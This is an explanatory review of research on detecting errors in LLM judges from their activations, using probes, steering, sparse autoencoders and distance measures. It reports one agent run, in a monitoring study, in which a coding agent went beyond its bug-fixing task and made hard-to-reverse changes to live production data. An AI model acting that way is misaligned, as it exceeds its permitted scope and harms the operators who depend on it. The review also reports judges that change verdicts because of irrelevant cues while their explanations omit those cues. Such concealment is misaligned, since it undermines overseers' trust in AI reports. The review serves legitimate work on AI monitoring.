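# Detecting the errors of LLM judges from their activations, and how this relates to hallucination and out-of-distribution detection

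## What is an LLM judge, how does it fail, and what can be read inside it?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that scores or compares pieces of text, usually the outputs of other language models. Developers use judges when no simple rule can grade the text, as with an essay or a customer-service conversation, and paying people to read every answer would cost too much. The judge's output, called its verdict, is often wrong. Some researchers now try to detect wrong verdicts from the judge's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing a verdict. This work is related to two older areas of research. One detects hallucinations, which are statements in a model's output that are false or that its source does not support, and the other detects out-of-distribution inputs, which are inputs unlike the reference data.

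### Formats and uses

A pointwise judge reads a question and a single answer and returns either a score, such as a number from 1 to 10, or a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". A pairwise judge reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Some pairwise judges also give scores. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) uses three pairwise variants, in which the judge names a winner, gives each answer a number, or picks a step on a five-step scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) adds a listwise form for longer lists of answers.

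In a pairwise comparison, the judge picks a winner even when both answers are poor, so the verdict doesn't show how good either answer is. A score does, provided the judge applies the same scale to every item. Most judges are general-purpose models given a written prompt, but developers also train models specifically for judging, including reward models, which output a number instead of text.

Benchmarks are the most visible use of LLM judges. Arena-Hard ranks models on difficult prompts. A judge compares a candidate model's answer with a baseline model's answer, in both orders, and the benchmark averages the verdicts into a score. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) ran GPT-4.1 as the judge three times on the same 500 prompts and answers, with the same instructions. The overall scores were about one point apart, but between any two runs the outcome (win, loss or tie) changed on 21.2%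 of prompts on average. The changes went in both directions and mostly cancelled out. A judge's overall scores can therefore be stable enough to rank two models even when its verdicts on individual prompts are too inconsistent to trust.

In monitoring, the individual verdict matters most. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) had 16 models rate the severity of 2,904 runs of AI coding agents from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophe). In one run, an agent asked to fix a bug and write tests also ran a full production pipeline, making changes to live data that would be hard to reverse. The judges gave this run scores from 2 to 7, while the reference score was 8. With an alert threshold of 7, only some of the judges would have sent the run to a human reviewer. Because other language models produced the reference score, the disagreement between judges is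 stronger evidence here than their distance from 8.

Developers also use judges to record which answers are better, and train new models on these records, called preference data. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three judges score 15,406 candidate answers under five scoring formats, then kept the top-scoring answers as training data. With yes/no verdicts, answers tied for the top score on 77–78% of prompts, so most selections were random. Across 66 fine-tuned models, training on the selected answers worked better than training on randomly chosen ones, but the researchers did not detect an advantage for any format over another.

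### Four standards of failure

Researchers use four standards to decide whether a judge's verdict is wrong. The standards measure different things, so a judge can meet one and fail another.

**Surface cues can change the verdict.** A surface cue is a feature of an answer that should not affect its score, such as its length, its position in the prompt or the name of its supposed author. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests seven such cues and formally defines an unbiased judge. Let $s(x)$ be the score for input $x$, and let $T$ be an edit that changes the surface of an answer but not its content. An unbiased judge satisfies $\mathbb{E}[s(T(x))] = \mathbb{E}[s(x)]$, meaning that the edit does not change the score on average. The test compares the judge's own scores with and without the edit, so it does not require knowing the correct score.

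Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) catalogued 12 biases of judges in *Justice or Prejudice?*, and newer models still show some of them. For *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark for finance agents, three judges compared 20,000 pairs of queries, then compared them again in swapped order. The most consistent judge changed its choice of winner in 11% of pairs and the least consistent in 21%, mostly where the judge's preference was weak. Scores also vary with language. When Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) presented the same content in 23 languages in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, average scores differed by about half a point on a five-point scale, with higher scores for languages that have less training data.

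**The verdict disagrees with human labels.** *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected 224 exam answers from high-school students, which experts had marked against a step-by-step rubric. Four LLM judges then marked the same answers. The best judge differed from the expert score by two points or more on 26.3% of the answers, and the worst on 48.7%. A second human grader re-marked 50 of the answers and never differed by that much, so vagueness in the rubric cannot explain the gap. The judges did better on solutions to the same problems written by language models. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, made large errors on 12.8% of these solutions, compared with 28.7% of the students' answers.

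Judges do much better on other tasks. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), a GPT-5.6 Sol judge matched human annotators on 90–93% of answers about little-known facts. Human labels are also noisy, especially on matters of taste, so a judge that disagrees with them is not always wrong.

**The verdict contradicts a checkable truth.** A calculation, a software test or the state of a database can show that the judge is wrong. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) used 45,441 experimental records to compute the correct answers to 755 questions about perovskite solar cells. Six question-answering systems then produced 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were correct, and Claude Opus 5.5 judged them all. Given only the question and the system's answer, it accepted 11.1% of the wrong answers and rejected 30.7% of the correct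 ones.

Wrong answers outnumbered correct ones by about four to one, so at those rates about 400 of the roughly 1,040 answers the judge accepted were wrong. The judge's estimate of the systems' overall accuracy, 23.0%, was still close to the true figure because its wrong acceptances and wrong rejections partly offset each other.

The same judge agreed with the truth 99.4% of the time when it was given the computed answer. Giving it retrieved passages from the scientific literature instead raised agreement only slightly, from 84.9% with no help to 86.1%, because eight passages are too few to settle a question about the median of hundreds of devices. The judge never had the number, so it could not be recovered from the judge's activations, though they might still show that the judge was guessing.

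*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) supports the same conclusion. Its ten judges also saw the verified answer, and they averaged 96.5% accuracy on 600 question-answer pairs. That figure is somewhat inflated because, for most pairs, the researchers used the judges' own near-unanimous vote as the correct label.

A checkable standard can also be narrower than what people care about. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) describes a judge that reversed a nine-point gap between two customer-service agents by penalising a procedural habit that the official reward does not count. Whether the judge or the reward was wrong depends on what the agent's operator wants. Li therefore treats test results and database states as reference standards rather than ground truth.

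**The verdict changes with the output format.** In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026), Google's Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake as 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. These answers conflict only mildly, since 3 is the middle of the scale, but larger samples show the same inconsistency. *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) changed only the numerical scale, for example from 0–5 to 0–100, and converted all the scores to a common 100-point scale. On average across twelve alternative scales, 14.2% of scores differed by more than 10 points from the score on the 0–5 scale.

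Some of that movement may be ordinary variation between runs of the same judge. Yorke measured both effects on the same prompts. Asking for only the verdict label, without reasoning, changed 41.6% of outcomes, while rerunning the unaltered prompt changed 21.2%. The label-only prompt also dropped several other instructions, so the format may not explain the whole increase. Most of the changed outcomes became ties, and only 4.0% of prompts switched from one winner to the other.

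A judge can meet one of these standards and fail another. The evaluators that Zhou and colleagues tested often picked the better of two answers more than 90% of the time in every language, which is good by the human-label standard. But when the same pass mark was used for every language, the share of answers that the reward models accepted differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages. A judge that ignores every surface cue can also be consistently wrong. If a verdict flips when the order or format changes, the judge is inconsistent, but the flip alone does not show which verdict was wrong.

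The standard matters for error detection because it determines which of a detector's training examples count as errors. Two benchmarks that recur in this research use different standards. *VERA* (2026) describes JudgeBench as testing whether a judge can tell objectively correct answers from incorrect ones, and LLMBar as testing whether it can recognise which answer follows the instructions when the pair is designed to mislead it. A detector's good results on one benchmark therefore don't show how well it would do on the other.

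### What a judge computes on the way to a verdict

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. The vectors at each layer are the model's activations, also called hidden states.

A layer does not replace the vector that reaches it. It computes an update and adds it on, so that at each token position

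$$h_{l+1} = h_l + f_l(h_l),$$

where $h_l$ is the vector before layer $l$ and $f_l$ is that layer's contribution, which can also draw on other positions. Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) introduced the picture of this running sum as a "residual stream". Because layers add, whatever an early layer contributes can remain available further up. *Talking Heads* traced a case of this in two small models, where certain layers write information into a narrow part of the stream and later layers read it out.

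The stream runs separately at every token position, so researchers have to choose which position to read. In the usual design, each position can draw on earlier positions but not later ones, so the vector at the final token before the verdict can reflect the instructions, the question and the whole answer. Xu and colleagues record that vector at every layer. Radharapu and colleagues also use the last token, and because their judges write out their reasoning before deciding, the vector can reflect that reasoning too.

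**Probes.** A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train on activations while the model itself stays frozen. The commonest kind computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $h$ is the activation, $w$ a list of learned weights, $b$ a constant, and $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. To build an error detector, one runs the judge on examples whose correct verdict is known, labels each verdict right or wrong, and fits $w$ and $b$ so that $p$ comes out high for the wrong ones. Probes tend to work best on the kind of data they were fitted to. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes them as typically restricted to their training domain, though with some surprisingly good exceptions.

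**Directions.** The probe's weights $w$ form a vector, and moving an activation along it raises the probe's output. Such a vector is called a direction, meaning a line in activation space along which some property varies. One can also find a direction without a probe, by averaging the activations over each of two contrasting sets of inputs, such as answers with and without a flattering author's name, and subtracting one average from the other. Both methods rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes as the view that models encode concepts "as linear directions or low-dimensional subspaces". The success of probes supports the weak version of this hypothesis, that many concepts have a direction, much more than the strong version, that every activation is a sum of a few such concepts.

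**Steering.** Researchers can also intervene. During a run they add a multiple of a direction $v$ to the activations at some layer,

$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

and let the remaining layers proceed as normal. If the score rises for positive $\alpha$ and falls for negative $\alpha$, while random vectors of the same length do little, the direction has a causal influence on the verdict. A probe alone cannot establish that. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, separate three claims that are easy to run together: that one can decode some information from the activations, that changing those activations changes the verdict, and that the judge actually used the information in reaching its verdict. Probes bear on the first claim and steering on the second. Their own evidence, from 64 judges, does not extend to the third.

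**Sparse autoencoders.** A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx \sum_j a_j d_j,$$

where the $d_j$ are the dictionary's directions and nearly all the weights $a_j$ are zero for any given input. Nobody tells the SAE what to look for. As *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) explains, it trains on reconstructing the activation, without the labels a probe needs, and people work out afterwards what its entries seem to represent. The attraction is that an entry might turn out to mean something legible, such as "cites an authority". But the method takes on the strong version of the linear hypothesis, an assumption that *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists among its weaknesses. Nor does the extra machinery reliably pay off in accuracy: *Why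 Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites evaluations in which SAE features did not consistently beat simple linear baselines.

### Two measures

Researchers usually grade a detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a judge has issued five verdicts, three right and two wrong, and the detector gives each a suspicion score. The wrong verdicts get 0.9 and 0.4, and the right ones get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Of the 2 × 3 = 6 pairs of a wrong verdict and a right one, the detector scores the wrong verdict higher in all but one, the pair with scores 0.4 and 0.6. Its AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. A tied pair would count as half. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

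AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all five would leave it at 0.83, so checking whether a suspicion score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of error requires a separate measure of calibration. AUROC also does not set a threshold for review. In this example, reviewing every verdict that scores above 0.5 would catch one error, miss the other and recheck one sound verdict. When errors are rare, a detector with the same AUROC can raise mostly false alarms.

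Mahalanobis distance serves a different purpose. It measures how far a point lies from the centre of a reference set, in units of that set's own spread, and needs no labels of right and wrong. For a point $x$,

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the reference set and $\Sigma$ its covariance matrix, a table of how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. Take two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 4 and 1 and a mean at the origin. The point (2, 0) lies at distance $\sqrt{2^2/4} = 1$, and the point (0, 2) at distance $\sqrt{2^2/1} = 2$. A ruler would put both at 2. But the reference data spread widely along the first coordinate and narrowly along the second, so a step of 2 is ordinary in one case and unusual in the other.

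Xu and colleagues use this distance to measure how far a surface cue has pushed a judge's activations away from those for unaltered answers. The calculation is harder with thousands of coordinates, because a covariance matrix estimated from fewer examples than coordinates has no inverse, and researchers must simplify or adjust it first. A large distance is only a sign of unfamiliarity, since a judge may grade an unusual answer correctly and a typical one incorrectly.

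### Who can look inside

All these methods require access to the judge's activations. The company that runs a judge has this access. An outside user of a commercial model normally receives only its text, sometimes with the probability of each word, and so can't fit a probe to the model or steer it. Outsiders can use these methods only on open-weight judges, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone can run the model.

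Published research documents errors in some of the strongest judges but examines the inner workings of other, mostly smaller ones. Several of the failures measured above come from closed models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-4.1. Xu and colleagues measured the scoring behaviour of seven judges but read the activations of only three, all open models of 8 to 14 billion parameters. All 64 judges in the study by Mukherjee and Sitaram are also open-weight, as are the five whose inner workings Feldhus and colleagues examined. For now, only the owner of a frontier model can test whether a detector that works on an 8-billion-parameter judge would also work on that model.

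## Can activations show that an irrelevant cue will sway the judge?

A judge's written explanation is a poor guide to whether a surface cue affected its verdict. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) added cues about an answer's origin, age or social context to pairwise comparisons, and the judges often changed their verdicts without mentioning the cues. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) found a similar omission in models that answer multiple-choice questions. Adding one sentence that presented a wrong option as an expert's conclusion made three models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose it. When the models had to explain their answers, three of the four tested mentioned the expert in at most 1.8% of cases.

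A cue can change the verdict only by changing the judge's computation, so its influence may also be detectable in the activations. But the changes that affect the verdict are hard to distinguish from the many that don't.

An early attempt, *Discovering Bias in Latent Space* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), studied question-answering models, not judges, and tried to stop them from favouring an option because of its position. Its method, SteerFair, needs no correct answers. It takes a set of questions and attaches the first option to each as its answer, right or wrong, producing text that follows the rule "always choose the first option". It does the same for the other positions, finds the main axis of variation in the activations for each set, and steers the model away from a combination of these axes.

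The accuracy of the model InstructBLIP on one set of yes/no questions about images had depended heavily on whether the prompt asked for "yes or no" or "no or yes". The standard deviation in accuracy between the two wordings fell from 0.242 to 0.006, so the model became more consistent, but its average accuracy went from 51% to 50%, about what guessing would give.

### Seven cues and an unchanged answer

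Xu and colleagues applied the same idea to judges on a larger scale. They drew 4,500 questions, 500 from each of nine benchmarks, covering mathematics, science, common sense and social reasoning. Six models wrote the answers. The researchers then made 14 altered versions of every answer, a favourable and an unfavourable one for each of seven cues. Seven judges scored the results from 1 to 10.

One question asks where a man is if he is lying on soft moss and looking up at trees. The answer, "forest", and the reasoning for it stay the same in every version. For four of the cues, the researchers only added a label or a note. For Authority they also inserted citation markers, and for Verbosity and Sentiment a language model reworded the text. The table describes the versions and shows the mean change in Llama-3.1-8B's score, which averaged 5.84 for unaltered answers.

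| Cue | Favourable version | Change | Unfavourable version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwagon | Note that 96% of reviewers rated the answer highly | −0.46 | Note that only 19% did | −1.56 |
| Diversity | Note that an LGBTQ+ advocate wrote it | −0.19 | Note that a known extremist wrote it | −0.94 |
| Authority | An academic citation | +0.02 | "Citation needed" markers | −0.79 |
| Verbosity | Slightly padded wording | +0.16 | Clipped wording | −0.60 |
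| Refinement | Note that the answer has had careful revision | +0.77 | Note that it is raw, unreviewed AI output | −0.57 |
| Prestige | The label "GPT-4" | +0.01 | The label "GPT-2" | −0.38 |
| Sentiment | Scholarly tone | +0.17 | Irritated tone | −0.07 |

Unfavourable cues lowered an answer's score far more than favourable cues raised it. Of the favourable cues, only the claim of careful revision clearly raised scores, and praise from other reviewers lowered them. The same asymmetry appeared in all seven judges. Average losses ranged from 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 to 0.94 for Qwen3-14B, while average gains ranged from 0.02 to 0.24. These gains exclude the two favourable cues that lowered scores. Including them reduces Llama's gain from 0.24 to 0.07.

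The standard prompt told judges that only exceptional answers deserve a 7 or more. This kept the average score near the middle of the scale, so a lack of room at the top does not explain the pattern.

These cues may not all be irrelevant. A note that four in five reviewers did not rate an answer highly is arguably evidence about the answer. To check, Xu and colleagues asked computer science students to compare altered answers with the originals for every cue except Prestige. The average ratings stayed within 0.06 of "equivalent" on a five-point scale. But the students saw both versions and could confirm that the content matched, whereas the judge scored one version at a time. A person who saw only the annotated version might well mark it down too.

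The shifts could also be smaller in an ordinary setup, where the judge sees the question. The formal definition of the task gives the judge a question and an answer, but the published prompt templates have a slot only for the answer. If the judges worked without the question, they had less to go on besides the framing.

### From paired activations to a direction

The researchers looked inside three of the seven judges: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B. Most of the detailed results come from Llama. For each altered answer, they ran the judge on both versions and recorded the activation at the last token before the score, at every layer. They then subtracted one from the other:

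$$\Delta h_l = h_l(x_{\text{altered}}) - h_l(x_{\text{original}}).$$

The subtraction cancels much of what the two inputs share, such as the subject of the question, and leaves what the cue changed at layer $l$.

Many cues changed the activations but not the score, so the researchers kept only the pairs in which the score moved as expected by at least two points. They then used two methods to estimate an activation direction from these pairs.

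The first family of estimators summarises the differences $\Delta h_l$ by their mean, geometric median (an average that outliers affect less) or first principal component (the axis along which they vary most).

The second family finds a boundary between two groups of activations and takes the direction perpendicular to it. The first group comes from the unaltered answers. The second comes from altered answers that lost at least two points and whose activations are farther from the centre of the first group, by Mahalanobis distance, than those of 90% of the unaltered answers. The standard methods used to find the boundary are linear discriminant analysis, logistic regression and a support vector machine.

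The cosine between any two of the six resulting unit vectors measures how closely their directions agree, with 1 meaning the same direction and 0 meaning perpendicular. Within each family the cosines were at least 0.91, and between the families they ran from 0.55 to 0.65. Two random directions in Llama's 4,096 coordinates would almost always have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so the two families clearly have something in common. Still, a cosine of 0.6 is an angle of 53 degrees, so there is no single "bias direction" that every reasonable method finds.

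Both selection steps also make a clean result more likely. If every example in the sample lost two points, the estimated direction will partly reflect the lower score itself, whatever caused it. The researchers also picked a cloud of points because it was far from the baseline, which makes the two easy to separate.

### The shape of the displacement

On a two-dimensional map of Llama's activations at layer 25 of 32, the unaltered answers form a tight cluster, and most of the altered ones lie well away from it. The grouping does not match score or benchmark, which suggests that it comes from the cues rather than the subject matter.

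Such maps reduce thousands of coordinates to two, and the result depends on the method used. When Xu and colleagues looked at the axes that carry over 80% of the variance in the raw activations, altered and unaltered answers overlapped. The cues shift activations along axes that carry less of the variance.

For each cue, $\Delta h_l$ varies mostly along a few axes. In the five altered versions that the researchers examined at layer 25, the first component accounts for 39–47% of the variance, the first three for 71–79% and the first five for 84–89%. They therefore describe each cue's effect as having three to five dimensions. Different cues also produce different displacements. Those from the "known extremist" note and from the claim of careful revision overlap at layer 5 but form separate groups by layer 25.

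The signal gets stronger in later layers by some measures but not all. At layer 5, 32% of the altered inputs lay beyond the distance that only 10% of unaltered answers exceed, and at layer 31, 87% did. Between those layers, the cosine between two of the boundary methods rose from 0.52 to 0.94. But the AUROC of a plain classifier that detects altered inputs peaked at 0.94 around layers 10 to 15 and then fell to 0.87. Xu and colleagues suggest that the middle layers still carry the cue's wording, which is easy to detect, and that later layers carry more of its effect on the score.

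The three judges share some of this structure. After the researchers rotated the activation spaces into alignment, the directions for the same cue in different judges had cosines of 0.47 to 0.62, which is too low for a detector fitted to one judge to work unchanged on another.

### What steering adds

A direction can separate altered answers from originals without affecting the score, so Xu and colleagues also tried steering. They added the direction to the activations for unaltered answers to see whether scores would move as if the cue were present, and subtracted it from the activations for altered answers to see whether scores would recover. They used the strongest steering that kept at least 93% of the outputs valid and the ranking of the answers reasonably intact.

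They measured the effect as the average distance scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Adding the Bandwagon direction to unaltered answers shifted scores by 3.43 points, and the other five versions tested shifted them by 0.85 to 2.65 points. Subtracting worked less completely, closing 52–62% of the gap between the altered and original scores for the three cues tested, or 45–54% on examples not used to estimate the direction.

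In one control, a random direction of the same length, applied at the same layer and strength, shifted scores by only 0.14 to 0.31 points, so an arbitrary change to the activations does not have the same effect. In a second control, the direction for a different cue shifted scores by 0.51 to 1.38 points, about three to four times as much as a random direction but less than half as much as the correct one. The directions for different cues therefore seem to have a common part and a part specific to each cue.

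The common part could be a direction for "lower score". For five of the six versions, steering had the largest effect at the last layer, where almost no computation remains before the model chooses a number. A vector that shifts the output from "6" towards "4" would work there without representing a cue. The swap control shows that this cannot be the whole explanation, as does the finding that subtracting the vector worked best earlier, between layers 20 and 29.

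Steering also moved scores about twice as far as the cues themselves did. The Bandwagon note shifted the distribution by 1.66 points, while steering along its direction shifted it by 3.43. An experimenter can therefore use the direction to control the score, but this does not show that a real note affects the judge in the same way. Xu and colleagues claim only that the direction is enough to change the score.

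Comparing a direction with a random one is a weak test, as one of Eftekharizadeh's experiments shows. A direction fitted to an expert cue had a larger effect than a random direction in all three repetitions. But when he scrambled the labels identifying the cues and fitted a new direction by the same procedure, it reproduced 61–76% of the effect. The fitting procedure alone had found a direction to which the model was sensitive. The experiment concerned a model explaining its own answers, so the percentages may not apply to judges. Still, Xu and colleagues did not report a scrambled-label control, and their swapped directions do not replace one, because each still comes from a real cue that lowered scores.

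### Predicting a drop in the score

In practice, someone who runs a judge would use this to learn when a particular score is too low. Xu and colleagues trained detectors for two easily confused targets.

The first target is whether the input contains an unfavourable cue, which was detected with an AUROC of 0.97. This mainly tests whether the activations reflect the cue's presence, so a detector can succeed even when the cue doesn't affect the judge's score.

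The second target is whether the judge will score the altered answer at least one point lower than the original, which counts as a judge failure by the surface-cue standard. The simplest detector was the best at predicting this in new domains. It measures how far the activation at each layer extends along two of the estimated directions, then combines these measurements into a single probability using logistic regression.

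The researchers trained on questions from six of the nine benchmarks and held out the other three entirely: SocialMaze (social reasoning), BBQ (social bias) and GPQA (graduate-level science). The table compares the AUROC of three detectors. The development questions are the ones they used to tune the detectors.

| Detector | Development questions | New questions, same six benchmarks | Three unseen benchmarks |
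|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only LLM | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Linear model on the bias directions | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Boosted decision trees on all features | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

On the whole test set, which mixes seen and unseen benchmarks, the linear detector scored 0.85 and the text-only LLM scored 0.63. The main text of *Inside the Unfair Judge* reports 0.85 as the in-domain result, but the appendix shows that it is the score on the whole test set.

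The boosted trees are more flexible, combining many small decision trees that each correct the errors of the ones before. They used about 120 features, including general descriptions of the activations unrelated to the cues. Such a model can learn rules that hold only for certain subjects. The "citation needed" markers lower an answer's score by 1.25 points on average on the biomedical questions of PubMedQA, but by only 0.41 on the school mathematics of GSM8K. On BBQ and SocialMaze, the note about an extremist author lowers the score by about two points, roughly three times as much as on any of the training benchmarks. Rules about subject and cue learned from the training benchmarks would therefore produce errors on BBQ and SocialMaze.

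Xu and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to the extra features, but the trees' flexibility seems to matter too. When they gave the trees only measurements along the bias directions, the AUROC fell from 0.92 in development to 0.83 on the full test set. The linear model, with much the same information, fell only from 0.88 to 0.85.

The comparison with the text-only LLM is weaker than it looks. GPT-4o-mini was given only the altered answer and a request to estimate whether a judge would mark it down. It had no training examples and no information about the particular judge, while the activation detectors learned from thousands of that judge's own scores. A text classifier trained on the same examples would be a fairer comparison, because it could learn from the words alone that a note about 19% of reviewers predicts a lower score.

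The reported average precision of 0.98 also deserves little weight. Average precision depends on how common the positive class is, and here the positive class is fair scores, which are the majority. The text-only detector reached 0.94 on the same measure.

### How much could the cue type explain?

The three held-out benchmarks contain new questions and subjects, but they use the same seven cues as the training data, mostly from the same templates. The cues also differ greatly in how much harm they do, from an average of 0.07 points for Sentiment to 1.56 for Bandwagon. A detector could therefore do well by identifying the cue and predicting its usual harm, without picking up anything about how the judge is handling the particular answer.

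By a rough calculation, a detector that ranked answers only by how harmful their cue had been on the six training benchmarks would have an AUROC of about 0.77 on the three unseen benchmarks. This estimate uses the average drop that Xu and colleagues list for each cue on each benchmark, and assumes that no score rose and that every score that fell did so by exactly two points. On the unseen benchmarks, 78% of the answers with the unfavourable Bandwagon note would then count as failures, compared with 3% of those in an irritated tone. If the scores fell by three points instead, the AUROC would be 0.72.

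These figures are illustrations, not estimates, because real scores also rise sometimes, which would blur the differences between cues and lower the figures. Still, they show that cue type alone could plausibly account for most of the gap between chance (0.5) and the reported 0.82.

The baselines in the appendix include detectors built on Mahalanobis distance, on general components of the activations and on various combinations, but none uses only the cue type, so they don't resolve this question. Xu and colleagues also repeated the experiment with five other choices of held-out benchmarks. The linear detector's AUROC stayed between 0.80 and 0.83, so the result does not depend on one lucky choice, but every version trained and tested the detector on the same seven cues.

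One baseline provides evidence about a related claim, that prediction depends on the bias directions. A logistic regression on general components of the activations, computed without reference to any cue, scored 0.84 on the full test set, compared with 0.85 for the detector built on the bias directions. The directions make for a compact detector, but most of the useful information is available without them.

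The score itself is another simple baseline that is missing. The detector uses the activation at the token just before the score, from layers up to the last. By the last layer, that activation practically determines the score. An answer that gets a 3 is more likely to have lost a point than one that gets an 8. Anyone running the judge already has the score, so a detector should have to outperform it.

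Three further results would show how much information the detector captures about individual answers. The first is its AUROC within each cue type, where recognising the cue doesn't help. The second is the AUROC of a detector that uses only the cue and the score. The third and most demanding is a test on a cue absent from training, such as training on six cues and testing on Bandwagon. The swap control gives some reason to expect partial success on this test, since the directions for different cues overlap. But in practice, people monitoring a judge will mostly face cues that nobody thought to include in training, and the 0.82 was not measured on such cues.

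### One cue at a time

Studying a single cue avoids part of this problem, because the detector gains nothing by telling cues apart. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tried to predict which pairwise verdicts would change when the two answers swapped positions. Linear probes on activations from before the verdict predicted these flips in all four judges tested. They outperformed a combined baseline on JudgeBench and also worked without retraining on MT-Bench, a different set of comparisons. Because every pair undergoes the same swap, the probes must detect something that varies between pairs. This may be how close the judge considers the two answers, since close calls flip easily. The paper therefore claims that the signal predicts flips, not that it causes them. *Opening LLM Judges* provides causal evidence by intervening on judges' activations to locate pathways that carry position and length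 bias.

Self-preference is harder to study because a judge that picks its own answer may be biased, or its answer may be better, and researchers need an outside standard of quality to tell which. *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a NeurIPS workshop paper, tried to separate the two cases. Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-3.5 each summarised 1,000 news articles, and Llama then chose the better summary of each pair. A panel of three other models voted on the same pairs. When Llama chose its own summary, the verdict counted as legitimate if the panel agreed and as biased if the panel preferred the other summary.

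The researchers built one kind of steering vector by subtracting the average activations for biased verdicts from those for unbiased ones, and another by searching for a vector that made the desired verdict more likely. They made each kind twice, once with the summaries' authors named in the prompt and once without. Three of the four vectors reversed 97% of the biased verdicts. A warning in the prompt reversed none, and fine-tuning the judge on the panel's choices reversed 49%.

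The same three vectors also reversed between 47% and 93% of the legitimate verdicts. The two made by subtracting averages reversed 87% and 93% of these, but only 20–23% of the verdicts in which Llama had rightly preferred GPT-3.5's summary. Barzdukas and colleagues conclude that self-preference may involve several directions or a nonlinear one. A simpler explanation is that these vectors push Llama towards choosing the other model's summary, which would correct nearly all of its biased votes for its own work but also reverse nearly all of the deserved ones. Fine-tuning corrected fewer errors but reversed only 11% of the legitimate verdicts, so it is safer when nobody knows in advance which verdicts are biased.

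The labels were also unreliable in the biased group, where they mattered most. People who checked 283 of the panel's decisions agreed with 80% of them overall but with only 44% in that group, where they sided with Llama more than half the time. Some of the 97% may therefore have been good verdicts that steering made worse.

Several of the same researchers later questioned how much self-preference there is to correct. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) noted that a judge tends to be unsure about questions it cannot answer itself, so it may vote for its own wrong answer much as it would for anyone's. They therefore replaced the judge's inferior answer with one from another model and measured how often the judge still voted for the replacement. They counted as self-preference only how much more often the judge voted for its own inferior answer.

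On translation, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own inferior outputs a 42% chance of winning on average, but only 3 of those 42 points remained after the correction. Across 37,448 comparisons, 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained, but Qwen2.5-72B kept 19 of its original 62 points on a multiple-choice knowledge test.

This criticism applies less to the cue experiments of Xu and colleagues, because they compare the judge's score for each answer with the cue to its score for the same answer without it. Self-preference doesn't allow such a comparison, because one cannot change who wrote an answer while keeping its text the same. A detector trained on the uncorrected labels would probably learn mainly to recognise questions on which the judge is unsure. It could still help catch wrong verdicts, but we would learn little from it about whether the judge favours its own answers.

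## Can activations tell how likely a verdict is to be right?

A detector that measures a judge's uncertainty would be useful in its own right, because irrelevant cues cause only some wrong verdicts and anyone running a judge wants to know how far to trust each verdict. The simplest method is to ask the judge how confident it is, but judges tend to overstate their confidence. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) asked GPT-4-turbo for its confidence in its verdicts on a set of chatbot answers. The model agreed with the majority of human annotators 72% of the time, and its stated confidence was off by about 22 percentage points on average.

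### A probe that outputs a probability

Radharapu and colleagues tried to get better estimates from the activations. They fitted a linear probe at the last token, with a label $y$ of 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The probe's output $p$, cut off at 0 and 1, is its estimate of the chance that the verdict is right. Training minimises the Brier score, the average squared gap between estimate and outcome:

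$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2.$$

This score is lowest when the probe's estimates match how often the verdicts are right. Suppose a group of verdicts has nearly identical activations, and 70% of the verdicts are right. If the probe outputs $p$ for each one, its expected score is $0.7(1-p)^2 + 0.3p^2$, which is smallest at $p = 0.7$.

The training data were 4,000 pairs of answers from Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). Half came from PPE Correctness, which covers questions with checkable answers in mathematics, science, coding and other subjects, so a verdict is right if it picks the correct answer. The other half came from PPE Preference, where a verdict is right if it agrees with a person's choice of the better answer.

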